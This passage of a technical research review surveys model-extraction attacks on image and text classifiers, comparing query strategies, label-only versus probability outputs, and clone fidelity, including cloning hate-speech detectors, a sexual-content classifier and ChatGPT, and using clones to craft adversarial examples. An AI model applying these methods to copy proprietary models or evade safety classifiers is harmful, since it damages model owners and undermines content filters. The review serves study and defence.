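A larger part of E3's success seems to come from a step that needs probabilities. Classifiers are often so confident that the smaller probabilities hardly affect the clone's training. The attacker can enlarge them by choosing a "temperature" τ above 1:

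$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 4, the husky photograph's probabilities of 67.5%, 30.3%, 2.0% and 0.2% become 40.7%, 33.3%, 17.0% and 9.1%. E3 uses a τ of 1,000 in this test. A hard label gives every class except the predicted one a probability of zero, which stays zero at any temperature, so E3's results don't show what an attacker could do with labels alone.

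### What the generator cannot draw

Public generators should help least with images that are rare on the web, and the medical tests in *Stealix* support this. On slides of tumor tissue, Stealix's clone reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the victim and 50% for guessing between the two classes. Prompts with class names did almost as well, at 61.8%. For grading eye disease from retina scans, Stealix reached 58.0% and unrelated photographs 56.1%. Prompts can't correct for Stable Diffusion's difficulty in generating anything that resembles a retina.

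A generator may also fail to produce images of things that are common on the web. When the victim was a public classifier that detects sexual content, the class-name prompts produced no usable examples of the "not safe" class, so the clone did no better than guessing. Stealix's clone of the same classifier reached 73.0% accuracy with 1,000 queries, compared with the victim's 92.0%.

Real images from the same field may be the better choice for copying medical classifiers. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They considered ImageNet unsuitable, so they sent the classifier 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received only labels. The best clone reached 77.05%, compared with 90.16% for the victim. They had also trained it on frames they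 hadn't sent, using labels predicted by earlier versions of the clone.

There is less evidence about industrial images. *DiMEx* names medical and industrial imaging as fields where attackers lack public photographs, but its tests use house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

### Is this still data-free?

None of these attacks is strictly data-free, because the public networks were trained on real images. The attacks by Shi and Wang and their colleagues are data-free in a looser sense, since the attacker sends only generated images. Stealix needs a real image of every class. Zhu and colleagues use the term most loosely, calling their attack "data-free" even though it sends 100,000 real photographs, because none of the photographs are the same kind of data as the victim's.

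*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that research on model stealing pays too little attention to what attackers know beforehand. In its experiments, this prior knowledge mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries, and attackers without it could compensate only by making more queries. Public generators and lists of class names are both examples of such knowledge. An attack's results would be easier to judge if every paper also reported the clone's accuracy and fidelity before the first query, as Shi and colleagues did for accuracy.

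## Can text classifiers be copied from labels?

Many services classify text, for example by sorting reviews into positive and negative. Attacks that nudge an input toward the decision boundary are hard to use on text, because an attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. Derivatives of the clone may show which direction to move an input to change the clone's answer, but a small step in that direction usually doesn't land on another word. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried using derivatives to choose word swaps, with little success. Pal and colleagues left out their DeepFool-based selection rules when they attacked text classifiers.

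Text is easier in other ways. Wikipedia supplies millions of sentences for free, and the attacker can start from a public language model. Most of this research uses BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words in a huge body of text, and the model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To make a classifier, an owner adds a small layer on top of BERT and trains the whole network on labeled examples. An attacker can train a copy the same way, using the victim's answers as labels.

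### Wikipedia as a source of queries

Krishna and colleagues trained BERT victims on three classification tasks. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. The attacker built queries from Wikipedia text, sent each victim as many as there were examples in its training set, and trained another BERT on the answers.

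| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy, probabilities | Clone's accuracy, labels only | Fidelity, probabilities | Fidelity, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The copied sentiment classifier performs nearly as well as the original, and the queries would have cost about $62 at Google's prices. Withholding the probabilities lowered the copies' accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on every task, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding them is not a viable defense.

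That conclusion seems right for SST2, but it may not extend to classifiers with many classes. These tasks have only two or three, so probabilities reveal little about which classes resemble each other. The victims were also often very confident. Of the six Wikipedia queries that the paper prints for SST2, four got an answer with more than 98% confidence, which is almost the same as a hard label. BoolQ is a poor test because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, and the clone had learned so little that switching to hard labels could not lower its accuracy much.

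More queries didn't close the gap on MNLI. The clone's accuracy rose only to 79.3% when it was trained on probabilities from ten times as many queries (almost 4 million). On SST2, a tenth of the queries was enough to reach 89.6%.

### Why nonsense works for some tasks

Krishna and colleagues also sent the victim models random words. One SST2 query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the victim classified it as negative with 76.54% confidence. A clone trained only on such queries reached 90.1% accuracy.

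A likely reason is that the sentiment of a short sentence often depends on one or two words. The attacker drew from the 10,000 most common words in a Wikipedia collection. If a query has 20 words on average, each word appears about 135 times across 67,349 queries, which should be enough to show which words make the victim output "negative". With a tenth as many queries, each word would appear about 13 times, and the clone's accuracy fell to 75.9%.

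For MNLI, the answer depends on how two sentences relate, so the attacker has to build some relation into the nonsense. Krishna and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, here with words from MNLI itself:

| Second sentence | Victim's usual answers | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New random words | Neutral or contradiction | 54.64% |
| The first sentence, shuffled | Entailment (it follows) | 66.56% |
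| The first sentence with three words replaced | A mixture of all three | 78.13% |

The first two methods fail because the victim hardly ever returns some of the classes, which is also why random noise fails on image classifiers. Replacing a few words makes the victim return all three classes, though a human reader would find the pairs meaningless.

On BoolQ, training on random words failed altogether. Krishna and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers provide too little information about such a complex task, or that the victim model was too inaccurate. A random paragraph also contains no facts to ask about, so the victim's answers can't show how it uses facts.

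Even when nonsense queries work, many of the answers are partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same reading-comprehension data, changing only the random seed. Measured by shared words, the victims' answers overlapped by an average of 90.4% on real questions but only 41.2% on nonsense. Queries on which the five agreed produced better clones. But an attacker has only one victim, so they can't check for this agreement directly.

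All these nonsense results rely on probabilities. The evidence for nonsense with labels alone is much less favorable. Pal and colleagues tested it on small convolutional networks that sort film-review sentences (MR), full film reviews (IMDB), news stories by topic (AG News) and questions by type (QC). The victims returned only labels, and the table shows fidelity:

| Task | 100,000 random-word queries | 10,000 random Wikipedia sentences | 30,000 random Wikipedia sentences | 30,000 sentences, best selection rule |
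|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | about 75% | 76.45% | 82.36% | 83.96% |
| IMDB | 53.23% | 71.67% | 79.23% | 82.90% |
| AG News | 35.50% | 74.51% | 84.20% | 87.04% |
| QC | 21.60% | 53.00% | 60.40% | 71.80% |

The 75% for MR is estimated from the average improvement Pal and colleagues report. Random words did fairly well only on short review sentences, the same kind of text as SST2. On full reviews, they were barely better than guessing. Choosing sentences by uncertainty or coverage helped on every task, most of all on QC, which has six classes. The QC test set has only about 500 questions, so differences of a few points on it mean little.

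Pal and colleagues' clones had no pretrained language model, which may be why they learned so little from nonsense text. Krishna and colleagues found that pretraining matters a great deal in the reading-comprehension task. When they replaced real inputs with Wikipedia-based ones, BERT's score fell from 90.6 to 86.1, while the score of a network without such pretraining fell from 79.5 to 58.9. Pretraining already gives a clone a model of how real sentences work, so it only has to learn from the queries how the victim responds to them.

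A clone can have abilities that its victim lacks. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a public multilingual model on gibberish labeled by a monolingual victim. The clone performed far better than the victim in several other languages.

### Choosing a few hundred sentences

Random Wikipedia sentences are a poor way to copy a classifier that looks for something rare. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, sent some to an online hate-speech detector, and one answer outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. Their method uses a public language model to find better sentences before sending any:

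1. Write a short description of the task, such as "This is a hate speech" or "This is a movie review."
2. Run a public model trained on MNLI over every sentence in the Wikipedia collection, and keep those that imply the description with a probability of at least 95%.
3. Sort the remaining sentences into as many clusters as the budget has queries, so that each cluster holds sentences with similar meanings.
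4. Send the sentence closest to the center of each cluster, and train the clone on the labels.

The second step finds relevant sentences, and the clustering avoids sending the victim near-duplicates. Victims and clones were BERT networks, and the victims returned only labels. The table gives average fidelity over ten runs. "Uncertain" means the attacker repeatedly sent the sentences for which the current clone's predictions were least certain.

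| Victim's task | Queries | Random | Uncertain | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

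With 191 random sentences, the hate-speech clone had an accuracy of exactly 50.0% in all ten runs, evidently because it had learned to give every message the same label. MeaeQ avoids this failure, and its advantage is greatest at the smallest query budgets. By 574 queries, choosing uncertain sentences worked almost as well as MeaeQ on hate speech. On AG News, MeaeQ's advantage was small at every budget, which Dai and colleagues attribute to Wikipedia's resemblance to news. They also found that random words didn't work well as queries.

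These query budgets are far smaller than those for images, and pretraining the clone probably explains much of the difference. On AG News, a BERT clone reached 82.3% fidelity with 960 random sentences. Pal and colleagues' networks needed 20,000 to reach 82.76%, though against a different victim.

### What do 1,000 labels add?

Suppose a victim sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker has BERT, a public collection of reviews and a budget of 1,000 queries. BERT's new last layer starts with random weights, so before the first query the clone matches the victim on about half of all reviews. Dai and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on their IMDB victim, choosing texts at random from three sources:

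| Labels | Fidelity, Wikipedia | Fidelity, SST2 sentences | Fidelity, IMDB reviews | Points gained per 100 labels, IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 53.4% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 21 |
| 320 | 63.2% | 76.5% | 84.7% | 4.6 |
| 800 | 66.8% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 0.2 |

The IMDB reviews are the victim's own training texts, which is the best case for the attacker. The SST2 sentences are also about films but are much shorter than reviews. With 1,000 labels, another public collection of full reviews would probably give a fidelity between these two, at roughly 80–85%.

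The clone learns most from the first hundred labels because BERT already represents "dreadful" and "a waste of two hours" by similar numbers, so a label on a review containing one phrase also teaches the clone about the other. This version of BERT has about 110 million weights, while a thousand two-class labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information. That is too little to learn English from, so the clone mostly learns which of the distinctions it can already make are relevant to matching the victim's labels.

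Later labels improve the clone less because it can already predict most of them. Near the end of the query budget, the attacker should send mixed reviews rather than glowing ones that the clone rates 99% positive.

The victim's labels may also add little because public reviews often come with star ratings, which are free labels. Dai and colleagues' victim was 89% accurate, so its answers would differ from the true labels on only about 110 of 1,000 typical reviews. An attacker who wants an accurate classifier can ignore the victim and train on the ratings. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* supports this with an MNLI experiment in which the attacker had part of the victim's training data. Clones trained on true labels, on the victim's labels and on its probabilities were almost equally accurate. An attacker who wants fidelity still needs the victim, because the ratings alone don't show which 110 or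 so reviews it labels differently.

Realistic text also reduces the number of queries needed. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, querying the victim with a tenth of the MNLI training pairs, about 39,000, produced a clone with 77.85% accuracy, compared with 83.64% for the victim. Krishna and colleagues needed ten times as many queries, based on Wikipedia text, to reach a similar accuracy, though their victim was a larger version of BERT.

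### Language models as authors and as rivals

An attacker without suitable text can have a language model write it. In *HateBench* (2025), researchers trained clones of three hate-speech detectors on the detectors' answers to about 5,800 texts written by language models. Fidelity was 93–96% on other texts from the same collection. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues confirmed the study's overall findings but judged them slightly overestimated because of bias in the data. The fidelity scores don't measure how well the clones match the detectors on messages that people write. The texts also came from a general benchmark, so the study doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by asking a language model for particular kinds of text, such as borderline cases.

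A language model may also make stealing a classifier unnecessary. Dai and colleagues told an early version of ChatGPT to label messages as hateful or not, and it was 83.26% accurate with no training examples. The hate-speech classifier they had trained as a victim scored 83.89%, a difference of about three messages in a test set of 478. They then used ChatGPT as a victim. After about 1,530 queries, their best clone from ten attempts matched it on 85.4% of messages.

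### How much evidence is there?

There is far less evidence for text than for images. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on image classifiers. The label-only results for text come mainly from three studies published between 2019 and 2023, and Karmakar and Basu's *Marich* also attacked BERT. The three studies cover eight tasks, none with more than six classes, so they are weak evidence about a classifier that sorts documents into hundreds of topics. None of the three studies copied a spam filter. Image attacks have often scored lower when other teams reran them, and text attacks have been rerun much less.

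Recent research on text has largely shifted from classifiers to models that generate text. The text section of *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) mainly covers recovering training data and attacks on large language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks, all of which train the clone on text generated by the victim. *Model Privacy* (2025) includes an attack on a classifier of toxic comments, but that classifier returns a probability rather than only a label.

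## How much does an attacker lose when probabilities are withheld?

Krishna and colleagues' text clones lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy when the victims returned only labels. Image clones usually lose more, and the loss is much harder to predict. It ranges from 2 to 55 points in published tests on CIFAR-10.

The fairest way to measure the loss is to run the same attack twice against the same victim, once with probabilities and once with labels. Only about a quarter of papers do this. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on image classifiers and list 11 as having tested both, though at least two more should be on that list.

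### What a probability adds

A soft label tells the clone how to rank the wrong classes. With the cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the clone's logit for class k up or down in proportion to $v_k - c_k$, where $v_k$ is the victim's answer for that class and $c_k$ is the clone's probability. Suppose the clone wrongly thinks that the husky photograph looks more like a cat than a wolf:

| Class | Victim | Clone | Push from probabilities | Push from the label |
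|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 67.5% | 50% | +0.18 | +0.50 |
| Wolf | 30.3% | 10% | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Cat | 2.0% | 30% | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Truck | 0.2% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The probabilities push "wolf" up more than any other class, while the label pushes it down.

Probabilities also show how near an input is to the decision boundary. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap between husky and wolf is ln(0.675/0.303), or about 0.8. At the boundary it would be zero. An attacker with only labels has to search for the boundary, which can easily take ten or more queries per image. Some attacks also estimate the victim's gradients from tiny changes in its probabilities, which rarely change the label.

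The attacker can even work back to the logits. Sanyal and colleagues do this in DFMS-SL, the soft-label version of DFMS-HL, using a formula from *Data-Free Model Extraction*:

$$\hat{z}_k = \ln p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j$$

For the husky photograph, this gives 2.6, 1.8, −0.9 and −3.4, which are the victim's logits minus their average. One answer from a victim with K classes therefore contains K − 1 independent numbers. DFMS-SL trains the clone to minimize the sum of the absolute differences between these values and the clone's, so an error on "truck" counts as much as an equal error on "husky".

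Withholding probabilities should matter less for ordinary photographs than for strange images. If the victim gives a photograph a 99% probability of being a cat, the label "cat" leaves out very little. But a generated pattern might get 19% for "cat" and 9% for each of the nine other classes. Training on the label then pushes the clone's probability for "cat" toward 100%, although the victim's was only 19%.

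### Twelve pairs on CIFAR-10

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compiles the scores that earlier attacks achieved on CIFAR-10 classifiers, including three attacks not yet discussed in this report. ES Attack, by Yuan, Ding and colleagues, and an attack by Hong, Huang and colleagues both use synthetic images. InverseNet, by Gong, Chen and colleagues, starts with unrelated photographs and tries to reconstruct images like the victim's training data.

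Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) reran Knockoff Nets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* to see whether it threatens realistic services. They sent each victim 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on the answers. When the victims returned probabilities, the attack worked well on most of them. The traffic-sign clone was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for its victim, and the bird clone was 70.9% accurate, compared with 77.2%. The attack was weaker when the victims returned only the predicted class.

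Some entries in the compilation need correcting. It lists 8 million queries for both versions of DFMS, but Sanyal and colleagues used 20 million for the version with probabilities. It also lists Copycat CNN's scores under probabilities, but that attack used only labels. The table below uses the DFMS paper's figures and adds Beetham and colleagues' results for DFME and the results from *CaBaGe*.

| Attack | Images sent | Queries (probabilities / labels) | With probabilities | Labels only | Points lost |
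|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS | Generated, from 40 classes of photographs | 20 million / 8 million | 93.96% | 92.06% | 1.9 |
| InverseNet (fidelity) | Photographs and reconstructions | 10,000 / 10,000 | 77.80% | 75.40% | 2.4 |
| CaBaGe | Generated | 20 million / 8 million | 94.36% | 89.28% | 5.1 |
| DFMS | Generated, from 10 classes of photographs | 20 million / 8 million | 90.88% | 85.53% | 5.4 |
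| DisGUIDE | Generated | 20 million / 8 million | 94.02% | 87.93% | 6.1 |
| DFMS | Generated, from drawn shapes | 20 million / 8 million | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.7 |
| ES Attack | Generated | over 1 million / over 1 million | 80.79% | 69.64% | 11.2 |
| Two clones (Beetham) | Generated | 20 million / 20 million | 91.34% | 78.72% | 12.6 |
| ActiveThief (fidelity) | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 / 10,000 | 77.29% | 64.23% | 13.1 |
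| DFME | Generated | 20 million / 20 million | 88.10% | 68.40% | 19.7 |
| Knockoff Nets (Atli) | ImageNet photographs | 100,000 / 100,000 | 88.2% | 53.6% | 34.6 |
| Hong and colleagues | Generated | 13 million / 6 million | 84.70% | 29.58% | 55.1 |

Except where marked, the scores are accuracies. Labels did worse in every pair, but half of the attacks lost less than 7 points.

Small differences between rows may be noise, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy of a label-only DisGUIDE clone can swing by more than 20 points late in an attack. The outcome also seems less predictable with labels alone. On CIFAR-100, the 95% confidence interval for DisGUIDE's accuracy was ±2.42 points with labels and ±0.88 with probabilities.

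### Do unequal budgets explain the gap?

In six of the twelve pairs, the attacker with probabilities also had more queries. The extra queries probably made little difference for DFMS, because its label-only version stopped improving before 8 million queries. Beetham and colleagues gave attacks on CIFAR-10 about 20 million queries with either kind of answer and found an even larger loss for DFMS, from 88.51% with probabilities to 79.61% with labels alone. The extra queries may matter more for CaBaGe, because its label-only clone was still improving near the end, from 87.93% after 6.32 million queries on average to 89.28% after 8 million.

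The two versions of DFMS also differ in their training loss. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the logit-matching loss with KL divergence, a more usual choice for soft labels, accuracy with probabilities fell from 91.24% to 88.40%. That would shrink the gap for drawn shapes from 6.7 points to 3.9. The larger gap is still an effect of withholding probabilities, because the logit-matching loss needs them. But an attacker who would otherwise train with KL divergence loses less accuracy when probabilities are withheld.

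### The loss is smallest on familiar images

The three DFMS rows are the best evidence that the choice of images matters, since they use the same attack and kind of victim. The loss was 1.9 points when the generator learned from 40 classes of photographs, 5.4 with 10 classes, and 6.7 with drawn shapes. Varied photographs apparently make up for most of the loss from withholding probabilities.

InverseNet and ActiveThief show the same pattern with far fewer queries. Their fidelities were almost equal with probabilities, at 77.80% and 77.29%, but InverseNet was 11 points ahead with only labels. InverseNet reconstructs images meant to resemble the victim's training data, while ActiveThief sends unmodified ImageNet photographs. The two teams attacked different victims, so this comparison is weaker than the one within DFMS.

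Beetham and colleagues' tests show how much the task matters. They gave each attack 2 million queries on the first four data sets below and 20 million on the last two:

| Victim's data | Two clones, probabilities | Two clones, labels | Points lost | DFME, probabilities | DFME, labels | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.36% | 99.25% | 0.1 | 99.15% | 97.85% | 1.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.72% | 95.43% | 0.3 | 95.33% | 93.87% | 1.5 |
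| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.40% | 93.20% | 3.2 | 96.35% | 85.69% | 10.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.17% | 80.53% | 10.6 | 85.17% | 48.91% | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | 78.72% | 12.6 | 88.10% | 68.40% | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.32% | 9.77% | 35.6 | 26.46% | 6.91% | 19.6 |

Unlike the two-clone attack, DFME uses the victim's answers to estimate its gradients, so it was expected to lose more accuracy when probabilities were withheld. It did on the first five data sets. On CIFAR-100 it lost fewer points, but only because its accuracy was very low even with probabilities.

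This explanation applies less well to digits and house numbers. When the victim returns only labels, DFME's gradient estimates are nearly worthless, yet it lost only 1.5 points on SVHN. Losing the gradients hurts only when the attacker needs them to find useful images, and almost any images seem good enough for copying a house-number classifier, since even random noise works fairly well.

### Results that don't fit

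DisGUIDE generates its images from noise, without using photographs, but it lost slightly less than DFMS did with drawn shapes when probabilities were withheld. A likely reason is that DisGUIDE balances its images across the classes, since resemblance to real images can't explain the result. The two-clone attack, which doesn't balance its images, lost twice as much as DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10.

The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-100. Without probabilities, DisGUIDE's clone accuracy fell from 69.47% to 58.72%, with 10 million queries both times. DFMS, which also balances the classes, fell from 44.86% to 35.78% in Beetham and colleagues' tests. The two-clone attack fell from 45.32% to 9.77%. Neglecting some classes does less harm when the attacker sees probabilities, because even the probabilities for an image classified as an oak contain some information about maples.

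Atli and colleagues' result is harder to explain. They sent real photographs, had no generator to train and used a pretrained clone, so the drop in accuracy should have been moderate, but it was 34.6 points. Other teams did much better with ImageNet labels. Jindal and colleagues' clone reached 75.64% accuracy with 30,000 labels chosen at random, and Pal and colleagues' reached 81.57% fidelity with 100,000. Atli and colleagues' clone therefore probably reached only 53.6% more because of how it was trained than because of what the labels contain. Training settings that suit probabilities may work badly for labels, which give a single class even when an image is ambiguous.

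An experiment by Beetham and colleagues shows directly that training details can matter this much. When they trained DFME's clone on labels with cross-entropy, it was only 56.35% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 68.40% when they switched to multi-margin loss, which falls to zero once the returned class's score leads every other class's by a fixed amount. This loss may have helped because it doesn't train the clone to be certain about every image. But it made the two-clone attack worse, so it doesn't help in every case.

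Zhuang and colleagues, also using DFME with 20 million queries, got 87.4% with probabilities and only 23.7% with labels. The two teams' DFME results are almost identical with probabilities but differ by 45 points with labels alone. Hong and colleagues' 29.58% may be another case of an attack that breaks down when only the type of answer changes. An owner can learn little from a 55-point loss about how well an attack designed for labels would do.

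In *StolenLoRA* (2025), withholding probabilities lowered the accuracy of a clone of the bird classifier by 8 points but raised that of a Caltech-256 clone by 5. The increase is a single result and could be due to chance in training.

### What the missing probabilities cost in queries

An attacker can make up for some of the missing information by sending more queries. If a paper reports how accuracy grew during the attack, we can convert the lost percentage points of accuracy into a number of extra queries.

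With labels alone, the two-clone attack on CIFAR-10 took 20 million queries to reach 78.72% accuracy. Beetham and colleagues report that with probabilities, the clone passed 75% after 3.57 million queries and 80% after 5.54 million. Linear interpolation puts it at 78.72% after about 5 million, so the attack needed about four times as many queries without probabilities.

ActiveThief gives a similar ratio at a much smaller scale. With probabilities, 10,000 queries gave a fidelity of 77.29%. With labels alone, fidelity was 64.23% after 10,000 queries and 78.36% after 30,000, so reaching 77.29% would take about 28,000. At Google's 2016 price, the extra 18,000 queries would cost $9, and the extra 15 million for the two-clone attack would cost $7,500.

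More queries don't always close the gap. With probabilities, CaBaGe reached 69.47% on CIFAR-100 after an average of 2.43 million queries. With labels alone, it reached only 64.45% after 10 million. Part of that difference arises because the label-only attacker also didn't know the number of classes.

These ratios are small compared with the factor of up to 100 that Tramèr and colleagues found for simple models, where confidence values let them solve for the victim's parameters exactly. An attacker who trains a clone of a neural network doesn't solve for its parameters, and so loses less when confidence values are withheld.

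### How much protection is that?

Returning only labels is a useful obstacle unless the attacker has good images, in which case it makes little difference. A competent attack on a ten-class classifier probably loses 5 to 13 points of accuracy or needs three to four times as many queries. With a hundred classes and no photographs, the loss is more often 10 points or more.

Older attacks with real data show that withholding probabilities protects little once the attacker has suitable images. Jagielski and colleagues had the victim's probabilities and images like its training data, and they also trained their clone on images they hadn't sent to the victim. The clone reached 90.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries and 93.29% with 4,000. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a label-only attack with the same kind of images reached 84.51% with 1,000 queries and 90.22% with 5,000. The methods and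 victims differ, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier attack's advantage shrinks from about 6 points to 3 as the budget grows.

Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 labels to train a clone that was 95.29% accurate, compared with 93.61% for the victim. The clone's fidelity was 93.40%, so probabilities could have raised it by at most 6.6 points. This test was the worst case for the owner, because the attacker had the victim's own training images and a pretrained network. When the attacker instead used photographs of the same ten kinds of object from another collection, the label-only clone was still 89.71% accurate.

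An owner who worries about adversarial examples gets somewhat more protection. Beetham and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 3/255, and measured how many fooled the CIFAR-10 victim:

| Clone used | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.59% | 54.71% |
| Two clones | 91.04% | 62.21% |
| DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% |

Without probabilities, the two-clone attack lost 13 points of accuracy, and its success rate at making the victim return a particular wrong class fell by 29 points, from 61.96% to 33.39%. Labels constrain the clone's answers more than its gradients, on which adversarial examples depend. The 61.96% rate, achieved with probabilities, is high for such small changes to the input. It exceeds the 55.01% that Beetham and colleagues got, without any queries, from a network trained on the victim's own training data.

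Withholding probabilities also protects a model less if the service reveals other information. Some services return an explanation with each label, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists a data-free attack that used labels and explanations to reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. The two-clone attack reached 78.72% with the same number of queries but only labels. These are different attacks, so explanations may not account for the whole difference, but an owner who hides probabilities has good reason to hide explanations too.

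## What decides a clone's score, and can published scores be compared?

Published attacks differ in many ways at once, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better method. Oliynyk and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment for *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). They trained three CIFAR-10 victims and attacked each in 180 ways, using only labels.

The three victims were SimpleNet, a small network with 91.76% accuracy; a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.61%; and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, with 97.14%. The 180 attacks combine three clone networks, three kinds of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing or altering the queries. The SimpleNet clones started from random weights, and the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 clones from ImageNet weights.

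### The choice of images

The attacker sent either the victim's own training images, photographs from CINIC-10 (another collection with the same ten classes), or pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. This table gives the fidelity of ResNet-18 clones to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries:

| Queries | Victim's own images | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
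| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

A thousand of the victim's own images produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. The CINIC-10 results may be slightly inflated, because the dataset combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, some queries were images that the victim or the clone had already trained on.

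The generated images also took some manual work, which a query count doesn't include. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and color, so the researchers listed about 30 kinds of bird instead. They also replaced "airplane" with "plane" because "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight.

Active learning, here a faster version of Pal and colleagues' combination of boundary distance and coverage, made better use of the generated images. With 10,000 queries it raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55%, more than the attacker got from sending all 45,000. The gains were less reliable with fewer queries. The table shows the change in percentage points for each victim:

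| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from scratch | ResNet-34 pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.77 | +1.92 | +1.08 |
| 5,000 | −0.16 | +3.14 | −2.15 |
| 10,000 | +3.28 | +5.15 | +4.98 |
| 20,000 | +1.23 | +2.60 | +4.46 |

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a clone trained on very few labels is too inaccurate to guide the choice of which images to send next. Chance probably contributes too. With randomly chosen images, fidelity to the pretrained victim fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000. Extra labels shouldn't make a clone worse, so differences of about 3 points in these results may mean little.

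### Right answers and mistakes

A single fidelity score hides a large difference between how well clones reproduce the victim's right answers and how well they reproduce its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two using joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models classify correctly. If $a_v$ is the victim's accuracy, J the joint accuracy and F the fidelity, then the clone matches

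$$r = \frac{J}{a_v} \quad\text{of the right answers and}\quad w = \frac{F - J}{1 - a_v} \quad\text{of the mistakes.}$$

For a ResNet-34 clone of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, after 45,000 queries with the victim's own images, J was 92.15% and F was 93.50%. That gives r = 98.44% and w = 21.13%. Their scores also imply what happened to each of the 10,000 test images:

| | Clone gives the same answer | Clone gives the true class instead | Clone gives another wrong class |
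|---|---|---|---|
| Victim right (9,361 images) | 9,215 | – | 146 |
| Victim wrong (639 images) | 135 | 452 | 52 |

The clone corrected more than two-thirds of the victim's mistakes, and each correction lowered its fidelity.

Rearranging the two formulas shows why fidelity depends on the victim's accuracy:

$$F = a_v\, r + (1 - a_v)\, w$$

Fidelity is an average of r and w, weighted by how often the victim is right. Since r is much larger than w, a more accurate victim yields a clone with higher fidelity. If r and w stayed the same but the victim were only 80% accurate, fidelity would drop from 93.5% to about 83%, even though the clone would copy the victim's right and wrong answers as well as before.

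A clone's fidelity can exceed its victim's accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues call a limiting factor for fidelity. One of their own clones had a fidelity of 91.95% to a victim with 91.76% accuracy. But a classifier that got every test image right would have a fidelity of 93.61% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, slightly more than the clone achieved, without ever querying it. High fidelity to an accurate victim is therefore weak evidence that the clone learned anything specific to that victim.

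The clone may have copied so few mistakes because of what the attacker sent. Networks usually classify almost all of their own training images correctly, so the victim's answers to these queries would have contained few errors to learn from. The results for the ResNet-18 clones fit this explanation. Here are the same two shares, worked out from their scores after 45,000 queries:

| Images sent | Clone's accuracy | Right answers matched | Mistakes matched |
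|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own | 95.29% | 97.7% | 29.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 89.43% | 92.8% | 43.2% |
| Generated | 77.10% | 80.1% | 36.6% |

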